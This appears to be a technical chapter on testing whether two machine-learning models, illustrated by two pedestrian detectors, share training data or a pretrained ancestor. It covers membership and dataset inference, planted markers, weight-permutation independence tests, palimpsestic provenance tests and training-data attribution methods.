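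The loss is also more complicated to calculate for a detector than for a classifier. A classifier gives one probability for the correct label, whereas a detector's loss combines the positions and classes of many boxes. If B's supplier labelled a shared photograph differently, training reduced B's loss on those labels, so the loss calculated from A's labels may show a weaker trace. An assessor should therefore measure how well a test works on detectors with known training data before relying on it for B.

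### Testing many records at once

At a 1% false positive rate, testing all 400,000 of A's images would produce about 4,000 false positives even if B had seen none of them. False-discovery control limits the expected share of false positives among the records flagged. A common method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts by giving each record a p-value. If n known non-members serve as the comparison, then

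p = (1 + number of non-members scoring at least as high) / (1 + n)

The assessor sorts the m tested records from lowest p-value to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k records. Here q is the share of false discoveries the assessor will accept, such as 5%.

Banaei and colleagues applied this procedure to the OLMo 2 documents with q at 5%. With the basic score, they identified no inserted documents, even when half of the candidates were members. With standardised scores, they identified about 54 of the 4,832, along with three false positives. Screening each group separately raised the number to 1,265, with 36 false positives, but they identified only five this way when 5% of candidates were members.

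Zhao and colleagues point out that the p-values aren't independent, because they all come from comparison with the same non-members. They adjust the p-values to allow for this, and the adjustment can be added to existing attacks. But the comparison scores come from imitations of the target model, so a poor imitation could still give misleading p-values.

The assessor of A and B trains 20 reference detectors on other driving footage and uses the offline version of the attack, adapted to the detectors' loss. The comparison group is 10,000 of the carmaker's images filmed after B's training ended. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the test identifies 150 of 5,000 images from B's surviving data, or 3%. This rate may be optimistic, because B also trained on similar footage that the reference detectors lacked.

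The assessor then tests 10,000 of A's images, chosen at random, and 104 are positive, compared with about 100 expected from false positives alone. With q at 5%, the assessor could identify images B trained on only if at least 20 scored higher than the entire comparison group. Only one does, so the assessor can't tell whether B trained on any particular image. The total is more informative than any single result, because if B had trained on all 10,000 and the 3% rate applied to them, about 300 should have been positive.

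## Testing a model for a whole dataset

The membership test couldn't determine whether B had trained on any one of A's images, but the total of 104 positives among 10,000 was informative. Dataset inference also uses combined results, testing a whole collection at once. The tester gathers suspected training records and comparable records that the model can't have seen, scores the model on each record, and checks whether the two groups' average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

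### Why pooling helps

Suppose that training on a record raises its score by δ on average, and that scores vary from record to record with a standard deviation of σ. With n suspected and n unseen records, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). If the model trained on all the suspected records, the expected difference, in standard errors, is

z = (δ/σ) × √(n/2)

When δ is a tenth of σ, a record from the training data outscores an unseen one only about 53% of the time. With 2,000 records of each kind, z is about 3.2, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tests. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on test questions that leak into training data, therefore treats the question about a whole dataset as much easier than the question about single records.

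Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, proved a version of this for a simple linear classifier. Some features of its inputs gave away the label and the rest were pure noise. Training on a record makes the classifier slightly more confident about that record's particular noise. As the training set grows, the noise from all the other records drowns this out, and a test of one record approaches a coin flip. But a larger training set also gives its owner more records to average, and in this model the two effects cancel. With 50,000 training records and 900 noise features, a single-record test would be right about 54% of the time, while a test that pooled all the records would almost never fail. (The paper prints 0.526 for the single-record test, but its formula gives 0.538.)

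### From stolen classifiers to language models

The 2021 method was for companies that suspected a rival of copying their model or its training data. Training tends to push training records further from the classifier's decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, so the method scores each record by its distance from that boundary. A tester who can only query the model adds more and more random noise to an image until the label changes, and repeats this 30 times. A small second network, trained on the owner's model, combines the 30 distances into one score. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, then compares the scores of the owner's private records with those of public records.

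In most of the theft scenarios that Maini and colleagues tried, fewer than 50 private records were enough to identify a stolen model at a 1% false positive rate. The test could return only "stolen" or "inconclusive", so it could never show that a model was not stolen. In the pedestrian example, the carmaker could train the second network on A and apply it to B. The carmaker would first have to define a distance for a detector's boxes, because they have no single label to change.

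The method can also wrongly implicate innocent developers. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows by proof and experiment that the method can flag a model trained on entirely separate data from the same distribution as the owner's. Two teams that filmed similar streets with similar cameras could easily have such datasets.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) redesigns the test for language models. The tester splits the set of suspected texts and the set of unseen texts in half. The tester then calculates 52 membership scores for each text in the first halves and fits a linear model to learn which scores separate the two groups. Finally, the tester applies the fitted weights to the second halves and runs a t-test to compare the groups. Using separate halves prevents chance patterns found during fitting from counting as evidence.

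The researchers tried this on the Pythia language models, which were trained on the Pile, a public text collection with more than 20 parts. With up to 1,000 texts from each group, the test detected training on all 20 parts they tried, and about 100 texts were enough for more than half of these parts. It raised no false alarms when both groups came from held-out texts. The test was stricter than its significance threshold of 0.1 suggests, because the researchers combined ten repeats in a way that required a p-value of about 0.01 from each.

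The 2024 version requires access to the model's loss. It also needs unseen texts that are private and come from the same distribution as the suspected ones. Later work tries to relax these requirements. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) needs only the words a model outputs. The tester fine-tunes the model on part of the suspected dataset and measures how far its outputs shift on the rest, because the shift is larger for data the model had already trained on. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also works without the model's output probabilities, but it excludes cases where the developer used fewer than half of the suspected records.

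*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a set of images at random into halves and measures how strongly a classifier's outputs on one half depend on its outputs on the other. Images that trained the same model should show more dependence. The tester judges whether the result is closer to that for known training images or that for known unseen images. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.87 for sets of 400 images to 0.99 for sets of 2,000. On a classifier of house numbers, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.83. B's surviving images could serve as the known training images, but A's images came from other cameras and might resemble neither reference group.

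Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods on 25 language models under more realistic conditions. The first was the 2024 test. The second, post-hoc dataset inference, replaces the unseen texts with synthetic ones. The third, CoDeC, checks whether showing a model one item from a dataset helps it predict another, since a model already trained on the dataset should gain less. Of 335 outcomes, 201 were correct. The totals for each method follow.

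| Method | Comparison records | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference (2024 version) | Real unseen texts | 105 of 144 |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | Synthetic texts | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | None | 71 of 144 |

CoDeC's total counts undecided results as incorrect. The synthetic texts failed mainly because the generator was trained on only 2,000 documents, and a classifier could easily tell its output from real text. With a generator trained on far more data, correct outcomes on one group of tests rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. The 2024 test wrongly indicated that all three OLMo 2 models had trained on the training questions of MMLU and DROP. It compared those questions with the benchmarks' test questions, which probably differ in difficulty or style.

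### The false positive rate nobody can measure

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that such mistakes point to a deeper problem. To prove that a model trained on some data, a tester has to show that the result would be unlikely if it hadn't. The false positive rate is therefore

P(test is positive | developer trained the model without the suspected data)

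This is a probability over models. To measure it, one would have to train many models on the original training set without the suspected data and count how often the test flags one. An outsider doesn't know what else was in the training set, and retraining a large model even once may cost too much.

Testers instead keep the one model they have and try the test on other records. The assessor did this by setting B's 1% threshold on footage filmed after B's training. The false positive rate measured this way can be very different from the actual rate. Suppose half of all detectors trained without A's images would do unusually well on them, but none would do well on the later footage. The actual false positive rate would be 50%, but testing on the later footage would give an estimate of zero.

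Pooling more records doesn't help, because all the scores come from the same model. The test depends on whether the comparison records show how the model would have scored the suspected records if it had not been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues examine three sources of comparison records.

A model can't have trained on records created after its training data was collected, but those records also differ from older ones in other ways. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tests "blind" classifiers, which look only at the records and never query the model. These classifiers beat the best reported attacks on all eight published evaluation datasets in the study. For example, WikiMIA compares old Wikipedia articles with articles from 2023 or later. At a 5% false positive rate, the best attack identified 43.2% of the older articles,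 while a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7%. For scientific papers, a classifier that used only the years of the works they cited beat the published attack.

Maini and colleagues had found the same weakness by replacing WikiMIA's older articles with other old articles that the Pythia models had certainly not trained on. A leading attack still ranked the replacements above the newer articles about 70% of the time, so it was detecting the articles' age. For B, later footage may show new car models, different weather or a replaced camera. The assessor should train a blind classifier to separate A's images from the later footage. If it succeeds, a difference in B's scores may have nothing to do with training. Failure is reassuring, but one group might still be easier for B in some way the classifier missed.

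**Debiased sets.** A tester can try to remove such differences by taking suspected records from just before the model's cutoff date and unseen ones from just after it. Even a one-month gap can matter. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain terms such as "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March. Their blind classifier slightly beat the published attack here too. Zhang and colleagues add that the stated cutoff date may be wrong, so the "unseen" records may be in the training data. The developer may also have collected that source a year earlier, in which case the training data contains older records but not the suspected ones. The test would then find nothing, and an assessor might wrongly take that as a sign of independence.

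**Unpublished drafts.** Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could compare a published text with its private drafts. But a final version is usually better written than a draft, and a model may assign it a higher probability for that reason. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, changed one word in each of 92 sentences from well-known novels to measure how sensitive models are to small edits. The model gave the original a higher probability in over 90% of pairs, and the gap was about the same whether the original had appeared once in the training data or a hundred times, so the models were responding to the author's choice of word. For A, the equivalent of drafts would be unused frames from the same drives, but the comparison would be misleading if staff had picked the sharpest frames for training.

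Publication creates another difficulty, because a model can learn about a published work from other sources. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version of the book, because Wikipedia discusses Harry Potter. For a copyright claim, that would be a false positive. This matters less to someone assessing independence, who would also want to know whether B had learned from something derived from A's images.

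### When the test can work

Zhang and colleagues accept that membership tests are sound when the tester controls the training, because the tester can then train models with and without the data. They object to using these tests on someone else's model. Banaei and colleagues had close control over OLMo 2's training and needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that it had trained on the collection.

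The comparison texts must be of the same kind as the dataset being tested. When 13 scientific papers that the model had never seen were compared with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had been trained on the papers. Training on other scientific papers had led the model to assign higher probability to all such papers, so testing more of them would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

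A developer auditing its own supply chain may be able to arrange these conditions. A contract could require the supplier to keep its training data and to retrain the detector several times without the suspected material. If the delivered detector had not trained on that material either, it would be one more model from the same process, and with 19 retrained detectors it would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest on the suspected images. Retraining a pedestrian detector 19 times is expensive, though far cheaper than doing the same with a large language model. B's supplier can't do this, because three-quarters of B's training data is lost.

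### Markers planted before training

A data owner can guarantee a limit on the false positive rate, without retraining any model, by marking the data before release. The owner prepares N possible markers, draws one at random and adds it to the data. When a suspect model appears, the owner measures its loss on all N markers and concludes that it was trained on the data if the added marker is among the k with the lowest loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that the false positive rate is then at most k/N.

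To prove this, suppose the developer trained the model without the marked data, and nothing else in the training depended on which marker the owner drew. The losses of any model that could have resulted put the N markers in a fixed order, and at most k of them can be among the first k. Since the owner drew the marker at random and the draw didn't affect the model, the chance that the drawn marker is among the first k is at most k/N. This holds for every possible model, so it also holds on average over all of them, however likely each one was.

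Suppose the carmaker had designed 1,000 faint textures before sharing any footage, picked one at random, and added it to pedestrians' clothing in 500 images. An assessor could then add each of the 1,000 textures to the same set of fresh pictures and calculate B's average loss for each texture. If the real texture had one of the ten lowest losses, the assessor could report that B was trained on the footage, with a false positive rate of at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If the carmaker had drawn two markers separately and each had one of the ten lowest losses among its candidates, the rate would be at most 1 in 10,000.

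The markers should carry no useful information, so that they don't influence anything else the developer might collect. Textures on clothing could also teach a detector a false cue, so the carmaker would have to mark only a few images or leave the marked ones out of A's own training. For text, the owner can use a watermark, which slightly favours certain words according to a random key. Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim passages recovered from a model as proof, but a pedestrian detector doesn't output text.

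Markers can't help with data that a developer has already used unmarked. If the carmaker marked A's images today, B could not have learned the marker, so the marker's rank would not show whether B had trained on the unmarked originals. The assessor also can't choose an existing feature, such as a scratch on a lens, and invent alternatives to it afterwards. The scratch wasn't picked at random from those alternatives, so B might do better with it for some unrelated reason.

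However, an earlier random choice made for another purpose can sometimes replace a marker. For example, many teams draw their test set at random. If B had learned nothing from either part of the carmaker's data, the carmaker's draw would have had no effect on B. The assessor could then simulate the draw thousands of times, recalculate the difference in B's scores each time, and see where the real difference ranks. The proof for markers also applies to these draws.

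### Using the test to rule sharing out

Most of this research is for people who want to prove that someone used their data. Their worst mistake is a false accusation, so they design tests to limit false positives and treat a negative result as inconclusive. An assessor who hopes to show that two channels have separate data should worry more about missed detections. These papers seldom limit those, and the k/N bound doesn't limit them either. If a supplier's cropping or blurring erased a marker, B would rank it no better than the others even after training on every marked image.

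In the audit by Zarzecki and colleagues, the results tables show that the 2024 test missed 25 of the 48 cases in which the model had trained on the data, including 10 of the 14 involving medical models. Szyller and colleagues found that the 2021 test could miss stolen data if the thief used adversarial training (training on deliberately distorted inputs), which lowered the accuracy of the thief's model by 6 to 13 percentage points. B's supplier might have used adversarial training to make the detector more robust and unintentionally hidden shared data.

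A leaked comparison set can also hide sharing. If the carmaker had once sent the supplier its whole archive, B might have trained on the held-out images as well as the suspected ones. B would then do equally well on both, and the test would find no difference.

Partial use is harder to detect than full use. If a developer used only a share s of the suspected records, the average difference shrinks to s times its full size, and the number of records needed grows by a factor of about 1/s². The 13 pairs in the OLMo 2 study were enough because the model had trained on one document from every pair. If it had trained on a document from only one pair in ten, the study would have needed about 1,200 pairs.

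The probability of a missed detection is also a probability over models, in this case those trained with the suspected data. An assessor can estimate it by training small detectors on known shares of A's images and checking how often the test misses their use. The estimate is reliable only if these detectors retain traces of their training data about as strongly as B does.

For A and B, suppose the carmaker drew one drive in 20 at random for its test set and never let those images leave its own servers. The assessor matches 5,000 of A's training images with 5,000 held-out images by district and time of day, and compares B's scores within each pair. If scores are roughly normal, the 3% detection rate on B's surviving images implies that full use of A's data would produce an average difference of about 0.31 standard deviations. The smallest share of A's images whose use the test has an 80%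 chance of detecting, at a 5% false positive rate, is then

s ≈ (1.645 + 0.842) / (0.31 × √pairs)

For 5,000 pairs this is about 11%, or 45,000 of A's 400,000 images. The true figure is probably higher, because images from the same drive resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of independent images. The assessor finds an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.014, so the test found no evidence that B trained on A's images.

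The same test is much weaker for the scenes that matter most. If A has 2,000 training images of pedestrians at night and the held-out drives contain only about 100, the assessor can form only about 100 pairs. The assessor again finds no difference, but if B had trained on half of A's images of pedestrians at night, the test would have had only a 46% chance of detecting it.

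## Checking whether two models descend from the same pretrained model

The tests so far checked whether B had learned from A's 400,000 driving images, so they would miss any overlap from pretraining. Developers often pretrain image networks on a version of ImageNet with about 1.28 million images. If the carmaker and B's supplier both started from the same public network pretrained this way, those images would make up about 76% of all the images A learned from and 56% of B's, even if the two sets of driving images had nothing in common.

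Language models often share a starting point. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, reported that 46.8% of 1,845 models that Korean developers published on Hugging Face between January and August were based on Qwen, a family of Chinese models. Two models picked at random from that list would both be based on Qwen about 22% of the time, though not necessarily on the same version.

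### Clues in the model files

An assessor with both sets of weights can start with a quick comparison of the number and width of the layers. A match is weak evidence of a common origin because many unrelated models use the same published architecture, and different widths don't rule out a common origin because developers sometimes cut a large model down to make a smaller one. The assessor can also compare the tokenizers of two language models, which are the lists of text fragments the models read and write, or the preprocessing constants of two image models, such as the average colour that the software subtracts from each picture. Developers often reuse tokenizers and constants, so a match is only a hint, although an unusual constant is more informative than a default one.

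Matching frozen layers are much better evidence. Teams often save computing power by leaving the early layers of a pretrained model unchanged during fine-tuning. Two channels made this way from one model would have identical weights in those layers. The assessor can hash each layer separately, and an exact match in any large trained layer is practically proof of a common origin. Rounding the weights to fit a smaller chip would change the hashes, so the assessor should also compare the weights directly.

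Weights that are merely similar are harder to interpret. KoreaTechDesk reported that Ko Suk-hyun, who heads the company Sionic AI, suggested that the Korean company Upstage might have fine-tuned a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air, to make Solar Open 100B. Ko found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale values inside a network. Upstage's chief executive called the similarity a statistical illusion and presented training logs and saved versions of the model, according to Digital Today. *solar vs glm*, an analysis that appears to come from Ko's own company, concluded that LayerNorm parameters alone can't settle the question.

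*modelDNA* (2026) describes a similar dispute over a model called Pangu. People argued for days about a similarity score of 0.927, until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated models.

### An exact test on the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate what unrelated models would score. The tests use a network's hidden units, the individual elements in its inner layers. Before training, software gives every unit random weights, so nothing distinguishes the first unit from the five-hundredth. Swapping the two, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Ordinary training treats all units alike, so it was just as likely to produce the swapped network as the original. But a fine-tuned model inherits the order of its parent's units.

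In the simplest version, the tester measures how close the two models' weights are, then randomly shuffles one model's hidden units and measures again. After 99 shuffles, the tester ranks the original measurement among all 100. If the models started from separate random weights, the original order is no more likely than any shuffled order to give the closest match, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first.

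A faster version skips the shuffling and pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using either their weights or their activations. It then calculates how strongly the positions of the paired units correlate. For unrelated models the pairing is random, so the correlation has a known distribution, which gives a p-value. With only ten units, a random pairing would match every unit with the one in the same position about once in 3.6 million attempts. Zhu and colleagues compared models with Meta's Llama-7B design, which have 32 layers of about 11,000 units each, and combined the p-values from all the layers into one.

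The p-value is exact, so if the models started from separate random weights, it will be 0.01 or less only 1% of the time, whatever data either model trained on. Dataset inference would need many retrained models to give this guarantee, but here each shuffle produces another equally likely version of the model with almost no computation. The guarantee requires assumptions about only one model's training, so the carmaker could rely on what it knows about A without trusting B's supplier.

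Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. The faster tests gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all 69 related pairs, while those for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for independent models. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

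### Reordered and altered weights

Someone who reorders B's hidden units after fine-tuning can defeat these tests without changing B's outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a robust version for networks with gated layers, in which each hidden unit receives its input through two sets of weights. Reordering the units must reorder both sets in the same way. The tester pairs the units of the two models using activations from one set, pairs them again using the other, and checks whether the two pairings agree. The pairings agree in related models even after reordering, but only by chance in unrelated models.

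The robust version doesn't guarantee an exact p-value, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly, and it detected every related pair. To imitate someone trying to evade the test, the researchers took a fine-tuned model and replaced its 32 gated layers, one at a time, with new layers trained to copy the originals' outputs. The weakest result for any replaced layer was still about 10⁻²⁶.

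The robust version also works on models of different sizes and can show which parts they share. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had probably used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It is important to check several parts of a model because results can differ even within one block. In the first block of StripedHyena-Nous-7B, the weight-based test found strong evidence of attention weights shared with Mistral-7B, but two of the block's other weight matrices gave p-values above 0.5.

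Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, describe a faster method that also withstands reordering. It multiplies the weights entering and leaving each block, removes a pattern that all such networks develop in training, and compares what remains. Three models derived from Llama 2 scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336, where 1 is a perfect match, while seven unrelated models scored at most 0.0004. The method works only on models of the same depth and width. It takes its threshold from the scores of unrelated models, and with seven of them, the lowest false positive rate it can guarantee is 1 in 8, despite the wide gap in scores.

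### What "independent" means in these tests

In these tests, two models count as independent if they started from separate random weights, whatever data they were trained on. To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points in training, from 100 million to 18 billion tokens. The p-values from the weights ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, and those from the robust test ranged from 0.03 to 0.81, so there was no consistent sign that the models were related.

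For Zhu and colleagues this was a success, because the models had no common ancestor. But the two models shared their entire training set, so an assessor of redundant channels who read "independent" in the usual engineering sense would be badly misled.

A model trained on another model's outputs can also pass as unrelated to it, even though it can inherit that model's mistakes. Thakur and Khoury trained new models from fresh weights to imitate existing ones. The new models scored 0.002 on average against the models they imitated, compared with 0.003 for unrelated models.

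| How the two models are related | Expected result of a weight test | Overlap in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Both fine-tuned from one pretrained model | Related | Everything the pretrained model learned from |
| Trained on one dataset from different random weights | Independent | Complete |
| One trained from fresh weights on the other's outputs | Independent | Indirect, through the outputs |
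| Trained on separate data from different random weights | Independent | None |

A very low p-value is therefore strong evidence of a large overlap. A high p-value can make shared starting weights unlikely, but it is not evidence about whether the models learned from the same data.

### Testing with the order of the training data

A tester who lacks B's weights may still be able to use B's predictions. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test based on the tendency of language models to retain recent training text better than older text. The tester takes passages from one model's training data, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and correlates those probabilities with the order in which the passages appeared in the first model's training.

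If the first developer shuffled the training data at random, a model unconnected to that training run should show no correlation between the order of the passages and the probabilities it assigns them, even if it trained on the same passages. This test therefore also gives an exact p-value. The tester needs a sample of the first model's training passages, their order, and the suspect model's probabilities for them. If the suspect model returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities from that text.

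The correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of ρ across n passages is about ρ√n standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore about 3.2 standard errors from zero with 100,000 passages and 10 with a million. According to their appendix, Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for models derived from Pythia and between one and five million for those derived from OLMo. In the main text, 100,000 and 5 million are numbers of tokens. Scoring a million 64-token passages with a model of about 7 billion weights took 75 minutes on one high-end processor.

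For 25 of 29 fine-tuned Pythia models, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less. The four exceptions were all among the smallest models tested, and fine-tuning had made three of them much worse at predicting ordinary text. All 12 OLMo derivatives had p-values below 10⁻⁴.

These results depended on having a good reference model. In one test on 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference, 0.008 with Meta's Llama 3 as the reference, and about 10⁻¹⁹ with a closely related Pythia model.

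The test can also expose errors in documentation. Pythia comes in two versions, one trained on the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy of it. The model published as pythia-2.8b-deduped showed no correlation with the order of the deduplicated data, but its p-value for the order of the original data was about 10⁻⁶⁰, so its publisher had probably mislabeled it.

To show that two models descend from the same pretrained model, an assessor would need the order in which the pretrained model saw its training data and would have to test both models against that order. Few developers publish it. Like the weight tests, this test doesn't detect shared data when the training runs were separate.

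### False alarms from similar outputs

Comparing two models' outputs is simpler. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a test that gives both models the same prompts, counts how often their answers match, and compares that rate with the rate for unrelated models. The test found 80% to 90% of true parent–child relationships, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real.

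But Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that the output test can mistake shared data for shared ancestry. Pythia-1.4b and its deduplicated counterpart were trained separately on largely the same text. Their outputs matched 79.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for Pythia-1.4b and a model fine-tuned from it, and between 49% and 65% for Pythia-1.4b and the unrelated reference models. The output test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵ for the two Pythia models, wrongly indicating that one derived from the other. The palimpsestic test gave p-values of 0.15 using one model's training order and 0.96 using the other's.

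Comparing outputs can also miss real descendants. Zhu and colleagues found that some unrelated models' predictions were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were, even though Llama 2 is CodeLlama's parent.

The false alarm between the Pythia siblings is still useful to an assessor of redundant channels, because the similarity probably came from shared training data. An unexpectedly high match between A and B would be a good reason to investigate further. But two good detectors will agree on most images because both are right, so the assessor should look mainly at the images they get wrong.

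### What carries over to vision models

Zhu et al. and Kuditipudi et al. tested only language models. The reasoning about hidden units should also apply to vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches but have similar layers. Many of these layers aren't gated, so the robust version of the test would first require training a gated network to imitate each one. Zhu et al. did this successfully for GPT-2. The assessor should test a detector's backbone, the part that usually comes from a pretrained model, because developers often train the remaining layers from scratch.

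Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, pretrained ten vision transformers on ImageNet and fine-tuned each in 24 ways. The fine-tuned models' weights were an average distance of 325 from their ancestor's, while the ten pretrained models' weights were 2,753 apart. Measuring the distance between two models' weights could therefore reveal a common ancestor, at least after light fine-tuning. But all ten pretrained models learned from the same images, so a large distance between two vision models doesn't show that they were trained on separate data.

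Working out the exact family tree was much harder. One published method did well when the fine-tuned models differed only in how long they had trained, but it failed almost completely when they differed in settings such as the learning rate. An assessor of two channels only needs to know whether they share a common ancestor.

Other methods tried on image networks also have limits. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) compared how vision models represent images and could usually tell same-family pairs from unrelated ones, with an AUC of 0.92. "Family" there can mean a similar design or type of training, so a match doesn't prove that two models share weights. Another method, Neural Lineage, requires the fine-tuning data, according to *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026). B's surviving images might be enough.

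The palimpsestic test may work less well on vision models than on language models. Image networks usually train on the same data many times, in a new order each time. When Kuditipudi and colleagues trained a tiny language model on the same stories ten times, it generally retained clear traces of only the last four or five orders. The traces were also weaker in smaller models, and most pedestrian detectors are far smaller than the language models the researchers tested.

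Suppose the carmaker started A from a public vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and B's backbone has the same design. The assessor finds no identical layers, and comparing the backbones gives a p-value of 0.41 on the exact test and 0.58 on the robust version. To check that the tests would have detected a common ancestor, the assessor fine-tunes A's public starting model on B's surviving 250,000 images and compares the result with A. Both tests give p-values below one in a million. B therefore probably didn't start from the same pretrained model as A, but it could have started from another one trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images.

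## Tracing shared errors back to training data

The searches so far started from training material that A and B might share. The assessor can also start from images in which both detectors miss the same pedestrian, and trace the errors back to the training images that led each detector to miss similar people. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example affected a particular output. If the same scene or labelling mistake contributed to the error in both models, the assessor has evidence that the overlap contributes to shared errors, which a count of shared files can't provide.

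### The effect of removing one example

Attribution methods estimate how a model's output would change if someone removed one training example and trained the model again. Measuring this directly for each of A's images would take 400,000 training runs, and even that wouldn't be enough, because two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that this noise often hides the effect of removing a single example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that the effect exists, but that seeing it requires averaging a very large number of runs.

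Even a small direct test requires many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of 1,024 text sequences. Estimates from LoGra, an attribution method, had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the measured effects.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a formula from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining. If a model trained on n examples, removing example z changes the loss on a test input q by about

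change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, a list giving the rate at which the loss would rise as each of the model's weights increased. ∇L(q) is the same list for the test input q. H, the Hessian, is a table describing how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Multiplying ∇L(z) by its inverse, H⁻¹, estimates how far the weights would move if z were absent. The ᵀ means that the formula multiplies this result by ∇L(q) entry by entry and adds up the products.

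A negative result means that removing z would lower the loss on q, so z pushed the model towards the error. A positive result means that z helped. (Some papers reverse the signs.)

The formula is easy to check on a model with a single weight. Suppose the model always predicts the average of its 100 training measurements, which is 5. The loss is half the squared error. One measurement is 14, and the correct answer for the test input is 4. The gradients are 5 − 14 = −9 for the measurement and 5 − 4 = 1 for the test input, and H is 1, so removing the measurement should lower the test loss by 0.09. Recalculating the average without it gives 4.91, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.413, a drop of 0.087.

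The formula is much harder to apply to neural networks. For a network with 10 million weights, H would have 100 trillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. EK-FAC, one of the best known, does this layer by layer. The formula also assumes that training settled at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of a deep network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate in small networks but often wrong in deep, wide ones.

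*TRAK* (2023) introduced a cheaper method, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress it into a much shorter list. For a classifier, the score is

score(z, q) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p)

where φ(z) and φ(q) are the compressed gradients of the two examples, Φ is a table of the compressed gradients of all the training examples, and p is the probability the model gives to z's correct label. ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian. TRAK usually combines the results from several trained models to reduce noise.

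Compressing gradients too much loses information. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) compared TRAK's top-ranked example with the one from an exact calculation. They matched in 68% of cases when each gradient was compressed to 1,350 numbers, but in only 26% when it was compressed to 450.

### Following the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) traces each example's effect through the whole training run, whereas influence functions and TRAK use only finished models. The method saves the model's state during training, then works backwards from the final loss. At each step, it calculates how the final loss would have changed if an example in that batch had counted slightly more. Adding these values over all steps gives the exact sensitivity of the final loss to that example. The method predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their sensitivities.

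Researchers usually check such predictions with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model many times, each time leaving out a different random group of examples, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss. A score of 1 means perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for older methods.

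*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 400 retrained models. SOURCE approximates the backward calculation, and TrackStar compresses gradients much as TRAK does.

| Method | What it needs besides the training data | Main cost | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A training run that can be repeated exactly | 3 to 5 training runs for each test input | 0.983 |
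| SOURCE | Several saved versions of the model | A Hessian estimate for each saved version | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final weights | A Hessian estimate and a gradient for every training example | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final weights | Compressed gradients, which later queries can reuse | 0.184 |

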